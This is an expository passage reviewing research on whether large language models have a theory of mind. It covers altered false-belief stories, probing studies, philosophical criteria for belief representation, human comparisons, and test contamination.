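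Kosinski also objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures neither prove that models never succeed nor show how often they do. He adds that no experiment can prove that an ability is absent. The objection about the number of tasks is somewhat weaker now that Shapira and colleagues have altered stories from across the whole set. Kosinski's own controls also weaken it for the older models. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 60% of the tasks when the true-belief stories were left out and 20% when they were included, so it failed at least one control in two thirds of the tasks it had seemed to solve.

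The two disagree on the burden of proof. Ullman wants researchers to start from a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, because people tend to see minds where there are none, even in the wind. He also declined to publish a method for generating altered stories in bulk, because a developer could train a model on its output, and the model would then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. Similarly, De Haan and colleagues later wrote new stories because newer models might have been trained on Ullman's.

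GPT-4's results fit the critics' view less well. The model passed most of Kosinski's tasks, including controls in which the character looks inside the container or is told the truth. It failed when the task required inferring from a box's material that the character could see inside. The rule "the character believes the label" is therefore too simple to describe GPT-4's behavior. A better candidate is "the character keeps her old belief unless the story more or less says that she learned otherwise." This rule is still narrower than a theory of mind, but it covers a good part of what a theory of mind does.

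Shapira and colleagues argue that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have the ability in general, and that success on one task proves little. By that standard many people would fail too, since the human participants in Gandhi and colleagues' study got 28% of the backward-belief questions about false beliefs wrong.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) defend a milder position in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski. They borrow it from animal research, where scientists try to rule out simple explanations, such as learned associations, before crediting a chimpanzee with insight into other minds. They suspect that developers trained newer models on false-belief tasks. Such a model would tend to attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story resembles those tasks, so they propose a transparent container as a test. They ran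 no tests, but GPT-4's score of zero on transparent containers in 2023 is what they would predict. They don't deny that a model could have a theory of mind, and ask only for several kinds of evidence that agree.

### Decoding a belief and understanding one

*Agentic Large Language Models* concludes from Zhu and colleagues' probing results that the models they tested can appreciate that somebody else's belief differs from their own. Someone who thinks failures on the altered stories refute theory of mind would say that this goes too far. The probes show that a model's activations contain information about what the character believes, and a system can contain such information without understanding what a belief is.

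Melanie Mitchell, a complexity researcher, made a similar point about Kosinski's first results. HOLO's *Do Large Language Models Display Emergent Theory of Mind?* quotes her as saying that language models can keep track of variables and attributes in simple stories, and that calling this theory of mind is "vast over-interpretation". A short program could keep a list of which milk each character has in mind. It would enter "Noor: oat" and change the entry only if the story said that she saw the swap. The list would always show Noor's belief correctly, but the program would contain nothing about how beliefs come from perception in general, or how they lead people to act.

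The stories used for probing don't rule out something like this. In BigToM, the text states whether Noor saw the swap, so the narrow rule that fits GPT-4's answers would give the right belief in every forward-belief story. A probe that reads the output of that rule would do just as well as one that reads the output of a theory of mind, so the critics can accept the probe results in full. Ullman has since softened a little on this point. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) allow that belief information in a model's activations could be suggestive evidence.

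On this view, language models lack the theory in "theory of mind". Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, define theory of mind as a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, which a person uses both to predict what others will do and to explain what they have done. In November 2024 they tested whether GPT-4o had any such model, even one unlike ours. In the test, a character stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. He has beliefs about which fruit each contains, and likes or dislikes apples and oranges. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open for all 243 combinations of beliefs, desires and actual contents. Its predictions agreed best with a set of rules that weighs beliefs, desires and effort together, but the test was easy because the nearby box is the right answer 85% of the time.

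Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival. Two genres replaced the fruits, and screenings starting in 5 and 90 minutes replaced the box and the basket, so every situation had an exact counterpart. A model that reasoned from general principles should make matching predictions in the two settings, but GPT-4o's predictions correlated at only 0.48. When asked what the character must want, given what he did and believed, its answers in the two settings correlated at 0.18. When GPT-4o inferred a belief or desire from an action, it also did not reliably predict that action from the same belief or desire.

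A probe that detects one belief in one kind of story can't reveal a gap like this. Llama-2-70B may have had the same trouble, since it usually identified what a BigToM character believed but was near chance at predicting what she would do. Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, though, and compared its scores with near-perfect consistency rather than with people's scores. People might not be perfectly consistent either, because waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film may not be the same kind of burden as walking across a room. The model also did much better when it had to infer only beliefs, and those inferences correlated at 0.78 across the two settings. The study is therefore weakest as evidence against belief inference, the part of theory of mind that the probes were meant to detect.

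## The view that the question depends on what theory of mind means

Ullman later joined Jennifer Hu and Felix Sosa in arguing that the dispute persists partly because the two sides are asking different questions. Hu and colleagues describe theory of mind as a function that takes what a person does and returns a mental state that would explain it. Researchers can ask whether a model arrives at the same mental state as people do, or whether it gets there by the same computation. Hu and colleagues think both sides can be right, because those who credit models with a theory of mind have mostly compared answers, while those who deny it have mostly used altered stories to argue that the computation is different.

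### Same answers or same computation

"The model has a theory of mind" can then mean any of three things, each of which includes the one before:

1. The model gives the same answers as people on tasks about mental states.
2. It also reaches those answers by the same computation as people.
3. That shared computation also works like a theory. It contains a general model of how mental states produce actions, and runs that model backwards to infer the mental states from the actions.

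The third claim is partly about people, and psychologists disagree about it. Some think we work out what other people believe by imagining ourselves in their place, while others think we go directly from visible cues to mental states. If either group is right, the claim is false of every model, even one that reasons as people do.

Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication. A table of the products of every pair of numbers up to some limit gives the same answers as a person who can multiply. The table passes if the test is whether the answers match, but fails if the test is whether it has learned the method people use, although people sometimes recall products from memory too.

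They also imagine a robot that takes the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its forehead. An engineer could program the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't make the test worthless for children, who aren't programmed to respond that way.

Probe results don't clearly belong under either question. A probe reads a value the model computes before it answers, but doesn't show how the model computed it.

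Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about the computation. People attribute mental states in too many situations to test a model on all of them, but a hypothesis about the computation also covers untested situations. One benchmark they recommend, AGENT, lets a model learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. It then tests the model on scenes where the character saves effort by going through a hole in a barrier. They also recommend BigToM because its template follows the causal path from perception to belief to action.

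Nobody knows for certain what *f* is. Hu and colleagues take no position on which account of human reasoning is correct, so their preferred question doesn't yet have a fixed standard for judging models.

Looking inside the model doesn't remove this difficulty. Hu and colleagues encourage such work but call it "not a cure-all", because a researcher has to decide which internal features matter and what to call them. Suppose a probe detects whether a statement matches what Noor last saw in the pitcher. One researcher might call that her belief. Another might call it a belief only if the model also uses it to predict what she will do. They could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the probe had found a belief. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the features in advance from an existing model of human reasoning, such as one that infers people's beliefs and goals by assuming that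 they act sensibly. Researchers would still need a definition of belief, but it would be explicit.

### When an internal state represents something

Philosophers have proposed accounts of what makes an internal state a representation. The least demanding is that the state carries information about something, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this philosophical work to probing and concludes that, if representing only requires carrying information, language models face no special barrier to representing the world. By this standard, successfully probing a model for a protagonist's belief would be enough to show that the model represents that belief.

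Many philosophers ask for more. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria and describes an experiment for each.

*Information.* The activations must carry information about the property, which a researcher shows by training a probe that works on new texts. If Z is the label and *h* the activations, the information they share is

I(Z; *h*) = H(Z) − H(Z | *h*) ≥ H(Z) − L,

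where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, H(Z | *h*) is the uncertainty left once the activations are known, and L is the probe's expected cross-entropy loss. With equal numbers of true and false labels, H(Z) is one bit. A similar bound uses accuracy alone. The 78% accuracy of Mistral-7B's best protagonist head guarantees about a quarter of a bit, and the 98% of its best oracle head about 0.85 bits.

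This criterion is easy to meet. If the activations preserve both which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap, they carry the whole bit of information, because a powerful enough classifier could combine the two facts itself. In her test of use, Harding counts only probes that could plausibly stand in for what the model's later layers do. She suggests that these probes should be linear and no larger than necessary.

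The *use* criterion requires the model to use the information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher removes only that information from the activations and checks that the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if a model is choosing the verb after "the man with the children", removing the information about whether the subject is singular should make it unsure between "is" and "are". A switch from "is" to "was" would not be evidence of use. In Noor's case, removing the information about her belief should make the model unsure which milk she thinks is in the pitcher, while a probe for the oracle belief should read the same as before.

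The activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

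A model misrepresents Noor's belief if she missed the swap but its activations indicate that she thinks the pitcher holds almond milk. In that case, correcting the activations should correct the answer. If the activations already represent her false belief correctly, the error must come from somewhere else. Mistral-7B answered 67% of false-belief questions wrongly, but the best probe misread only 24% of false-belief texts. Taken at face value, these figures mean that misrepresentation in the probed head could explain little more than a third of the wrong answers. However, Zhu and colleagues probed the model on texts without a question, and its activations may differ when it has one to answer.

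*Representation in large language models* (2025) has conditions much like Harding's information and use but leaves out the third criterion, misrepresentation. A mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success on a particular task, so representing or misrepresenting something doesn't by itself explain why a system succeeds or fails.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for a different case, a model's own beliefs. They concern whether a model internally marks statements as true or false and uses those marks when generating text. A probe for the oracle belief comes closer to this than a probe for Noor's belief, so the standards need some adapting to apply here.

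| Standard | For a model's own beliefs | For a probe of Noor's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true where the model ought to know the answer. | The probe is mostly right about what Noor believes, including when she is mistaken. |
| Coherence | The decoded beliefs are consistent, survive rewording and extend to sentences with "and" or "not". | If the probe reads that Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, it also reads that she rejects "the pitcher does not hold oat milk". |
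| Uniformity | One way of decoding works across subjects. | A probe trained on stories about drinks also works on stories about projectors or cats. |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, as a belief, in producing its text. | Changing the representation changes what the model writes about Noor's thoughts and actions. |

Each standard is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein want all four because each is too weak alone. Many other properties coincide with truth on the training sentences, such as being easy to verify online, so a probe may be detecting one of them instead. Coherence doesn't rule these out either, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as consistent as "this is true". Similarly, a probe for Noor's belief could be detecting whether the statement matches the last thing she saw.

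The probes on Mistral-7B do moderately well on accuracy. The evidence for uniformity is suggestive, since the attention heads that worked well on BigToM also tended to work well on ToMi. But this shows only that beliefs can be read from the same places in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a truth direction that flips from one subject to another as two different ways of decoding, even if it stayed in the same part of the model. Testing for use requires experiments that change the activations.

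Coherence is harder to apply to attributed beliefs, because rewording a belief can turn it into one the person doesn't hold. If two names refer to the same person, swapping them can't make a true statement about that person's location false, but it can change whether a character believes the statement if she doesn't know that both names refer to the same person. Psychologists have used this fact to distinguish two kinds of theory of mind.

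### Full and minimal theory of mind

Infants appear to pass some false-belief tests years before children can answer questions about false beliefs, and adults seem to follow other people's beliefs effortlessly in some experiments but with difficulty in others. To explain this, Apperly and Butterfill proposed in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-like States?* (2009) that people have two systems, one fast but rigid and the other flexible but demanding.

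Apperly and Butterfill modelled their two-system account on research on number. Fourteen-month-olds who see three objects go into a box tend to search it three times, but those who see four tend to search only once. Adults judging quantities at a glance are also precise only up to three or four. Apperly and Butterfill call this kind of restriction a signature limit, because it shows which system is at work. In *Cognitive Architecture of Belief Reasoning in Children and Adults*, Low, Apperly and colleagues (2016) add that infants, children and adults share the fast system, while the flexible one develops late.

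The fast system needs to represent something simpler than belief. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) compare this to avoiding poisonous food by smell. Someone who has never heard of toxins can stay fairly safe by refusing anything that smells foul. Butterfill and Apperly then look for something that can serve as a proxy for belief, as smell does for poison.

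Their answer uses two notions. A person *encounters* an object when it is near enough, well enough lit and not behind an opaque barrier. She *registers* it at a place if that is where she most recently encountered it. Four principles connect these notions to action:

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals.
2. A person can't act on an object she hasn't encountered.
3. To act on it successfully, she must register it where it really is.
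4. Whether or not she is right, she will act as if it were where she registers it.

Sally registers the marble as being in the basket, so by the fourth principle she will go to the basket. Anyone who followed these rules would pass the standard test without having any concept of belief. Butterfill and Apperly allow registration to cover properties other than location, so Noor can register the pitcher as containing oat milk.

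Unlike belief, registration doesn't depend on how someone thinks of a person or object. In one of Butterfill and Apperly's examples, Charly and Samantha are the same person, and Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore. It doesn't follow that he believes Samantha is there, since he may not know that Charly is Samantha. But if Mitch *registers* Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha. Someone who tracked only registrations couldn't understand why Mitch keeps looking for Samantha.

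For a minimal theory of mind, a language model would need to keep a value for each pair of character and object, update it when the character encounters the object again, and use it to predict what the character does. For a full theory of mind, it would also have to represent how the character thinks of the object, handle beliefs about other people's beliefs, and combine beliefs with desires to give reasons for actions. The Noor stories can't distinguish the two, because what Noor registers always matches what she believes. A story about Mitch could, because given the statement "Mitch believes that Samantha is in Baltimore", a probe that reads registrations should answer true, and one that reads beliefs should answer false.

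Models' answers don't match the minimal theory very well. Under that theory, John encounters the cat as soon as he comes back into the room, because a transparent box is not an opaque barrier. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 always failed such stories, though an auxiliary demand may explain the failures. It usually succeeded when somebody told the character about the move, but the four principles don't cover hearsay. Llama-2-70B doesn't fit either, because it struggled to predict actions from beliefs, which the fourth principle covers.

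There is also no particular reason to expect a language model to have the same signature limits as an infant. Butterfill and Apperly's fast system is simple because people have limited attention and working memory. A transformer has different limits, and its training text contains many stories about secret identities. Success on one of these stories would rule out a tracker that used only registrations, but it wouldn't show that the model had everything else a full theory of mind requires.

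### Whether definitions settle the dispute

Differing definitions of theory of mind don't fully settle the disagreement, because even a definition based only on answers, not reasoning, has to include answers to altered stories. GPT-3.5's wrong answer about Mark, who moved the cat himself, didn't match what people would say. Hu and colleagues report that people also do worse on altered stories, but that models do significantly worse than people. So for the models that failed, the evidence counts against even the weakest of the three claims.

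The stronger claims can also be made precise enough to test. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose writing a theory of mind as a small programming language with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Reasoning about a situation then means writing a program in that language. A three-year-old who can't represent false beliefs would have a more limited language than an adult, and a researcher could state exactly which situations the child's language doesn't cover. Researchers could use the same method to describe the theory of mind a language model is supposed to have.

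Some experiments already test one definition against another. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behaviour, from associative theory of mind, which only predicts behaviour from cues about mental states. Someone with causal theory of mind should be able to change a person's behaviour by changing that person's beliefs. In their game, a persuader chooses which facts to reveal to get a partner to pick a given policy proposal out of three. The partner starts without four of the nine facts. Learning a particular two of those four would lead it to pick the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead it to pick a different one.

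OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did very well at persuading a strictly rational bot when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. When it had to ask or infer this, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both conditions. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 has associative but not causal theory of mind. o3 may instead have understood how beliefs cause choices but been bad at planning a conversation that would reveal them. When people replaced the bot, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, so a test that measured only persuasion would have rated it above people.

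*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to report what someone else knows from the ability to act on it. Models carry out household tasks in a simulated home with partners who have seen different things, then answer questions about what the partners know. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of the questions correctly. Gemini-Pro succeeded in 7% of its attempts and answered 63% of the questions correctly. But the researchers had generated these tasks mainly from examples that leading models had failed to complete, which made success rates more likely to fall below question scores. On the standard half, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 39% of its attempts but answered only 28% of the questions correctly.

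## Why models fail altered stories, and which ones they still fail

A model that expects John to look for the cat in the wrong glass container could have gone wrong at several points. It may not know that people can see through glass, or it may know this but fail to infer that John will know where the cat is once he has seen it. Only the second error would reveal much about the model's theory of mind. Researchers have looked for the faulty step by editing the altered stories further and by giving them to people.

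### Spelling out one step at a time

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) adds the unstated steps, one at a time, to Shapira and colleagues' stories about transparent containers with false labels. If a model does better once a step is stated, it was probably failing to infer that step itself.

In one story, a transparent container in a freezer holds ice cream but has a label that reads "jam". Anna has never seen the container before. She reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The model completes "She loves eating…" with either "ice cream" or "jam". The right answer is "ice cream", because Anna can see what is inside. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered each version of 14 such stories 20 times. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

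| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
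| She reads the label, looks at the container and recognises what it says | not tested | 27% |
| She reads the label, looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency made no difference. This weakens Kosinski's defence of GPT-3, that it may have failed these stories because it didn't understand what "transparent" means. Pi and colleagues add that the models may still understand the word poorly. But if that were the only problem, telling the models that anyone can see inside should have fixed it.

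Adding that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's accuracy, though it stayed below 50%. Adding that she recognises what is inside raised it to 90%. This second addition nearly gives away the answer, since someone who recognises ice cream knows that it is ice cream. The 90% therefore shows mainly that GPT-4 can work out what Anna loves eating once the text says what she knows. It also rules out the explanation that GPT-4 originally failed because it couldn't infer her tastes from her delight.

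The last two rows are checks that Pi and colleagues added after seeing this result, when the version of GPT-3.5 they had used was no longer available. The checks test whether the longer sentence helped only because it put more words between the label and the question, or because it mentioned Anna's mind. A sentence of the same length about recognising what the container says took GPT-4 to just 27%, and one about visualising the contents took it to 56%. The visualising result is hard to interpret, because a person who has just read "jam" could visualise jam.

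### Whether the missing step is part of theory of mind

Pi and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it, an inference they consider arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. But they also think their results support the idea that altered stories add auxiliary demands, which can hide an ability the model has.

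Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is independent of the ability under test. Knowing that some plastic is transparent clearly meets this criterion, since one could know everything about plastic and nothing about minds. Inferring what a person believes from what she perceives does not meet it, since this inference is the first link in BigToM's causal template and even Butterfill and Apperly's minimal theory of mind includes it.

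However, GPT-4 could often make this inference in other stories. In one of Kosinski's true-belief controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before she reads the label. The story does not state that she recognises the popcorn. The same June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks with such controls included, so it usually concluded that someone who looks into an open bag knows what is in it. It failed when it had to combine the fact that the container is transparent with the fact that people learn about things by looking at them. This gap does count against its theory of mind, but it is much narrower than not understanding that seeing leads to knowing.

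### People fail two of the same changes

Ullman assumed that his changes wouldn't trouble anyone who has a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving such stories to 757 people. In one story, Lucy puts a carton of orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. The researchers wrote four altered versions of this story and of two others:

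- The containers are a transparent box and a glass-fronted cabinet.
- The juice stands *on* the cupboard and then *on* the fridge, and Lucy looks around when she comes back.
- Mia calls or texts Lucy to say that she is going to move the juice, and Lucy believes her.
- The question is about Mia, who moved the juice.

Each person answered a question about one version of one story, which gave about 150 answers per change. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the first three changes. Llama-2-70B did about as badly but consistently passed the questions about Mia. People passed the versions with the phone call and the question about Mia, but failed those with transparent containers and with the juice in plain view. In those versions, they too were likely to answer that Lucy would look where she had left it.

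Carelessness alone can't explain this, because people in the same study did well on the other two changes. Strachan and colleagues point to a difference in timing. Lucy learns about the move before she comes home if Mia phones, but if the juice is in plain view, she can learn about it only after she has walked in. Someone who pictures Lucy arriving home and heading for the cupboard understands what she believes, but has answered for a slightly earlier moment than the researchers intended.

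These results change how much we can infer from a failure. In the earlier illustration, one failure divided the odds that a model has a theory of mind by 19, because a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time. If half of all people gave the old answer to a story, the same failure would divide the odds by only 1.9. GPT-4's score of zero on the transparent-container transfer stories in Shapira and colleagues' tests is therefore weaker evidence against a theory of mind than it looks. Still, as Hu and colleagues note, the models did significantly worse than people on the altered stories, and a score of zero is lower than we would expect from someone who was only confused by the question.

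The phone-call story gives the critics better evidence, because people pass it and it requires no knowledge of glass or of what is visible from a doorway. But the models' results on it were inconsistent. GPT-4 failed it in Strachan and colleagues' study but had scored 83% on similar stories in Shapira and colleagues' tests, where it chose from a list of answers.

### Extra demands and the suggestions in the wording

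Hu and colleagues think the problem with altered stories will get worse. As models improve, researchers have to write more complicated stories to find ones they fail, and these require models to remember longer texts, follow more characters, cope with unfamiliar words, and reason more about physical objects. Psychologists have had the same difficulty with children, some of whom fail the standard task but pass versions with fewer of these demands.

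They propose listing a test's auxiliary demands and writing a control for each. For the transparent bag, a researcher could ask the model separately whether Sam can see the popcorn. If the model answers yes but still answers that Sam believes the bag holds chocolate, its error didn't come from missing that the bag is transparent.

Hu and colleagues also offer a pragmatic explanation, based on what people infer from a speaker's choice to mention something. Children usually watch puppets act out a false-belief story, and they can ignore irrelevant details. A reader gets only the details the writer chose to include, and generally assumes they were included for a reason. If a story about a transparent bag dwells on its label, the reader may conclude that the label will matter.

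One of Shapira and colleagues' altered stories shows how strong this pull can be. A hard drive holds audio files "yet, confusingly," is labeled "video files". A newly hired engineer finds it, her boss tells her to ignore the label, and then she reads the label. The expected answer is that she believes her boss. But the word "confusingly" leads the reader to expect that someone will be confused, and there seems to be little reason to mention that she reads the label unless it affects her. Shapira and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to be cooperative may make it give such details too much weight.

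The SCALPEL results contain a rough test of this idea. When Anna reads the label and then looks at the container, GPT-4 is right 40% of the time. If the story adds that she recognises what the container says, accuracy drops to 27%. The pragmatic explanation predicts this drop, since the addition is one more reference to the label. However, a reader could also take the added words to mean that the label was what Anna noticed.

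If the pragmatic explanation is right, the model misjudges the character because it is responding to what the writer seems to intend. That error would be odd evidence against theory of mind, since working out why a writer mentioned a label is itself a kind of mindreading. But a model could also learn the same habit from word patterns, because somebody is misled in most stories with a misleading label.

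### Forty-one open models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that a single verb can have a similar effect on people and models. They tested 41 open models from five families on ordinary transfer stories. In one, David leaves wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is away or while he is present. The passage then ends with "David thinks the wine is in the…" or "David looks for the wine in the…". The test used twelve stories with 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions differed in what the character knew, the final verb, and the order in which the two places were mentioned.

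For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places:

log odds = log P(old place) − log P(new place).

The log odds should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it. A model counts as sensitive to what David knows if its log odds differ reliably between the two cases. This is easier than answering correctly, because a model that always gives the garage the higher probability, but by a smaller margin when David saw the move, is sensitive and still gets every true-belief passage wrong.

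Only 14 of the 41 models were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56%, and the best model, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, reached 74.5%. The 613 people who read one passage each were right 82.7% of the time. A tenfold increase in model size added about 8 percentage points, but the trend doesn't seem to continue for long. Trott and colleagues also tried seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, and the best scored 73.4%.

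Both people and models chose the old place more often after "thinks" than after "looks for". Linguists have proposed that "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" weakly suggests that it isn't there, since a speaker who was sure would more naturally say "knows". The verb's effect on people was close to the average across the 41 models, but whether David saw the move affected people much more than it affected any model. Models apparently learn a verb's associations from text more easily than they learn how what a character saw affects what happens next.

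People scored only 82.7% on these stories, even though the stories had no trick in them. People made almost no mistakes on Strachan and colleagues' standard stories, so the format of a test matters a lot for people too. The models here had to answer immediately, from their probabilities for the next word. Rephrasing the passages as questions raised the fine-tuned models' average by less than three points.

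### Two stories that reasoning models still fail

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps. De Haan and colleagues tested four such models (GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini) and ran Claude a second time with its reasoning switched off. They wrote a new story for each of Ullman's changes. The table gives the scores on each story's two questions, where 1 is full credit and 0.5 is half.

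| Change | Claude | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | Grok-3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled shoe box is see-through | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| A driver can't read the road sign | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| A friend says to ignore the label | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Jake filled and labelled the box himself | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
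| A flower moves from a transparent bag to an aquarium | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A flower moves from *on* a chest to *on* a suitcase | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Lin phones Adu about moving the flower | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

On the ten questions left after excluding the two stories with zeros, Claude scored 10 points when it reasoned and 7 when it didn't. The reasoning models had no trouble with the phone-call story, which GPT-4 had failed in Strachan and colleagues' study. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a story that asks about the person who moved the object, but unfortunately they report no scores for it. Ullman's version of that question had produced the hardest of his results to explain away.

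In the chest story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room. He doesn't know what happened there while he was away. The expected answer is that he thinks the flower is on the suitcase, because it is in plain view. Claude listed the events in order, treated Adu's ignorance of the move as the key point, called the story "a classic false belief task", and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

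De Haan and colleagues doubt that Claude was merely matching the story to a familiar type. They suggest that the change is trivial only to someone who can picture the room, while a model has to work it out from words in many steps. But the story about the see-through shoe box is as visual as the other two, and all four reasoning models attributed the right belief about the box to Jake, though Grok-3-mini lost half a mark. Two other differences seem more important. The shoe box story adds that "you can see what is inside", and Jake has no earlier belief about the box to give up. Adu has an earlier belief, and the text never states that he notices the flower. GPT-4's answers in 2023 suggested the rule that a character keeps her old belief unless the story more or less says that she learned otherwise. This rule predicts both the new passes and the new failures.

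We should be cautious about these scores, though, because each change was tested with only one story, and an awkward phrase could account for a zero. The grading was also lenient. In the story about Jake's own label, Claude without reasoning first answered that he would believe the box contains Nike shoes. When the researchers asked "Why?", it treated the question as a challenge and changed its answer to toys, and they gave it half a mark. Lenient grading can turn a failure into a partial pass but can't produce a zero, so the zeros are more reliable than the other scores. All four models have been out since 2025, and their successors may do better.

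The expected answers are also debatable. The two stories on which models scored zero make the same changes as the two that people also failed, and arguably give the reader less help. Strachan and colleagues had Lucy look around the kitchen, but Adu only enters the room. One question is where Adu "will look for" the flower, which suggests that he hasn't seen it yet. "Adu thinks the flower is on the…" is fairer, but a reader could still think it refers to the moment he opens the door. Testing people on these stories would help settle this, but de Haan and colleagues tested only models. Until someone does, the zeros show that the models don't answer as the researchers intended, but not necessarily that they misjudge what Adu believes.

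### Too ready to see a false belief

De Haan and colleagues reprint another set of scores that is harder to attribute to the wording. Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected these scores in 2025 on a paraphrased version of the ToMi stories.

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning) | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
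| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its false-belief score rose dramatically, but its true-belief score fell by about as much, so its average hardly changed. The extra reasoning only made it more likely to answer that the character is mistaken. By contrast, o1 improved on true-belief questions with more reasoning, from 37% to 49%, and lost almost nothing on false-belief ones, though it still got about half the true-belief questions wrong.

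Mistral-7B mostly made the opposite mistake, reporting the facts regardless of what the character had seen. GPT-4o's scores suggest the same tendency. Pang and colleagues predicted that models trained on false-belief tasks would attribute false beliefs too readily, and o1-preview and o3-mini fit that prediction well. Both would have scored close to perfect on a test without true-belief controls.

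### Tests in the form of games

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, avoided the familiar stories by making the model a player in a game. Characters put objects into containers, move them, and come and go. The model can then pass without losing points, or give up half a point to tell or ask another character something. Finally, one character has to name what is in a particular container, and a right answer earns that character's team a point. The model should tell its teammate what is in the container if the contents changed while the teammate was out of the room, and pass if the teammate's belief is still true. A player who always assumed that the teammate was mistaken would be right only half the time.

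Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched people at judging what others knew. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had little effect on the recent models, but adding changes in what the teammate knew made them less accurate, which suggests that they were tracking that knowledge. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect. The human comparison rests on only ten people from online groups about AI alignment, and the game has no transparent containers. Even so, these results make it hard to argue from the two flower stories that recent models can't follow who knows what.

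Results from economic games point the same way, though less directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, against a program that decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, at 18.5 points per round, but reached about the human level, at 27.8, when it had to predict the program's move before choosing its own. This gain doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 could already predict its opponent's moves and just wasn't doing so, because higher earnings don't necessarily reflect a better understanding of the opponent. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4 points even though its predictions were worse than chance.

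### Published stories in the training data

The improvement since 2023 would mean much less if developers had trained their models on the published tests. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a failure. It is like adding an entry to their multiplication table whenever somebody finds a mistake, which raises the score without changing the method. They worry most about models available only through a company's servers, because the company can keep updating the model, possibly with the test questions that researchers send it. New stories then help only temporarily, since each may enter the training data after its first use.

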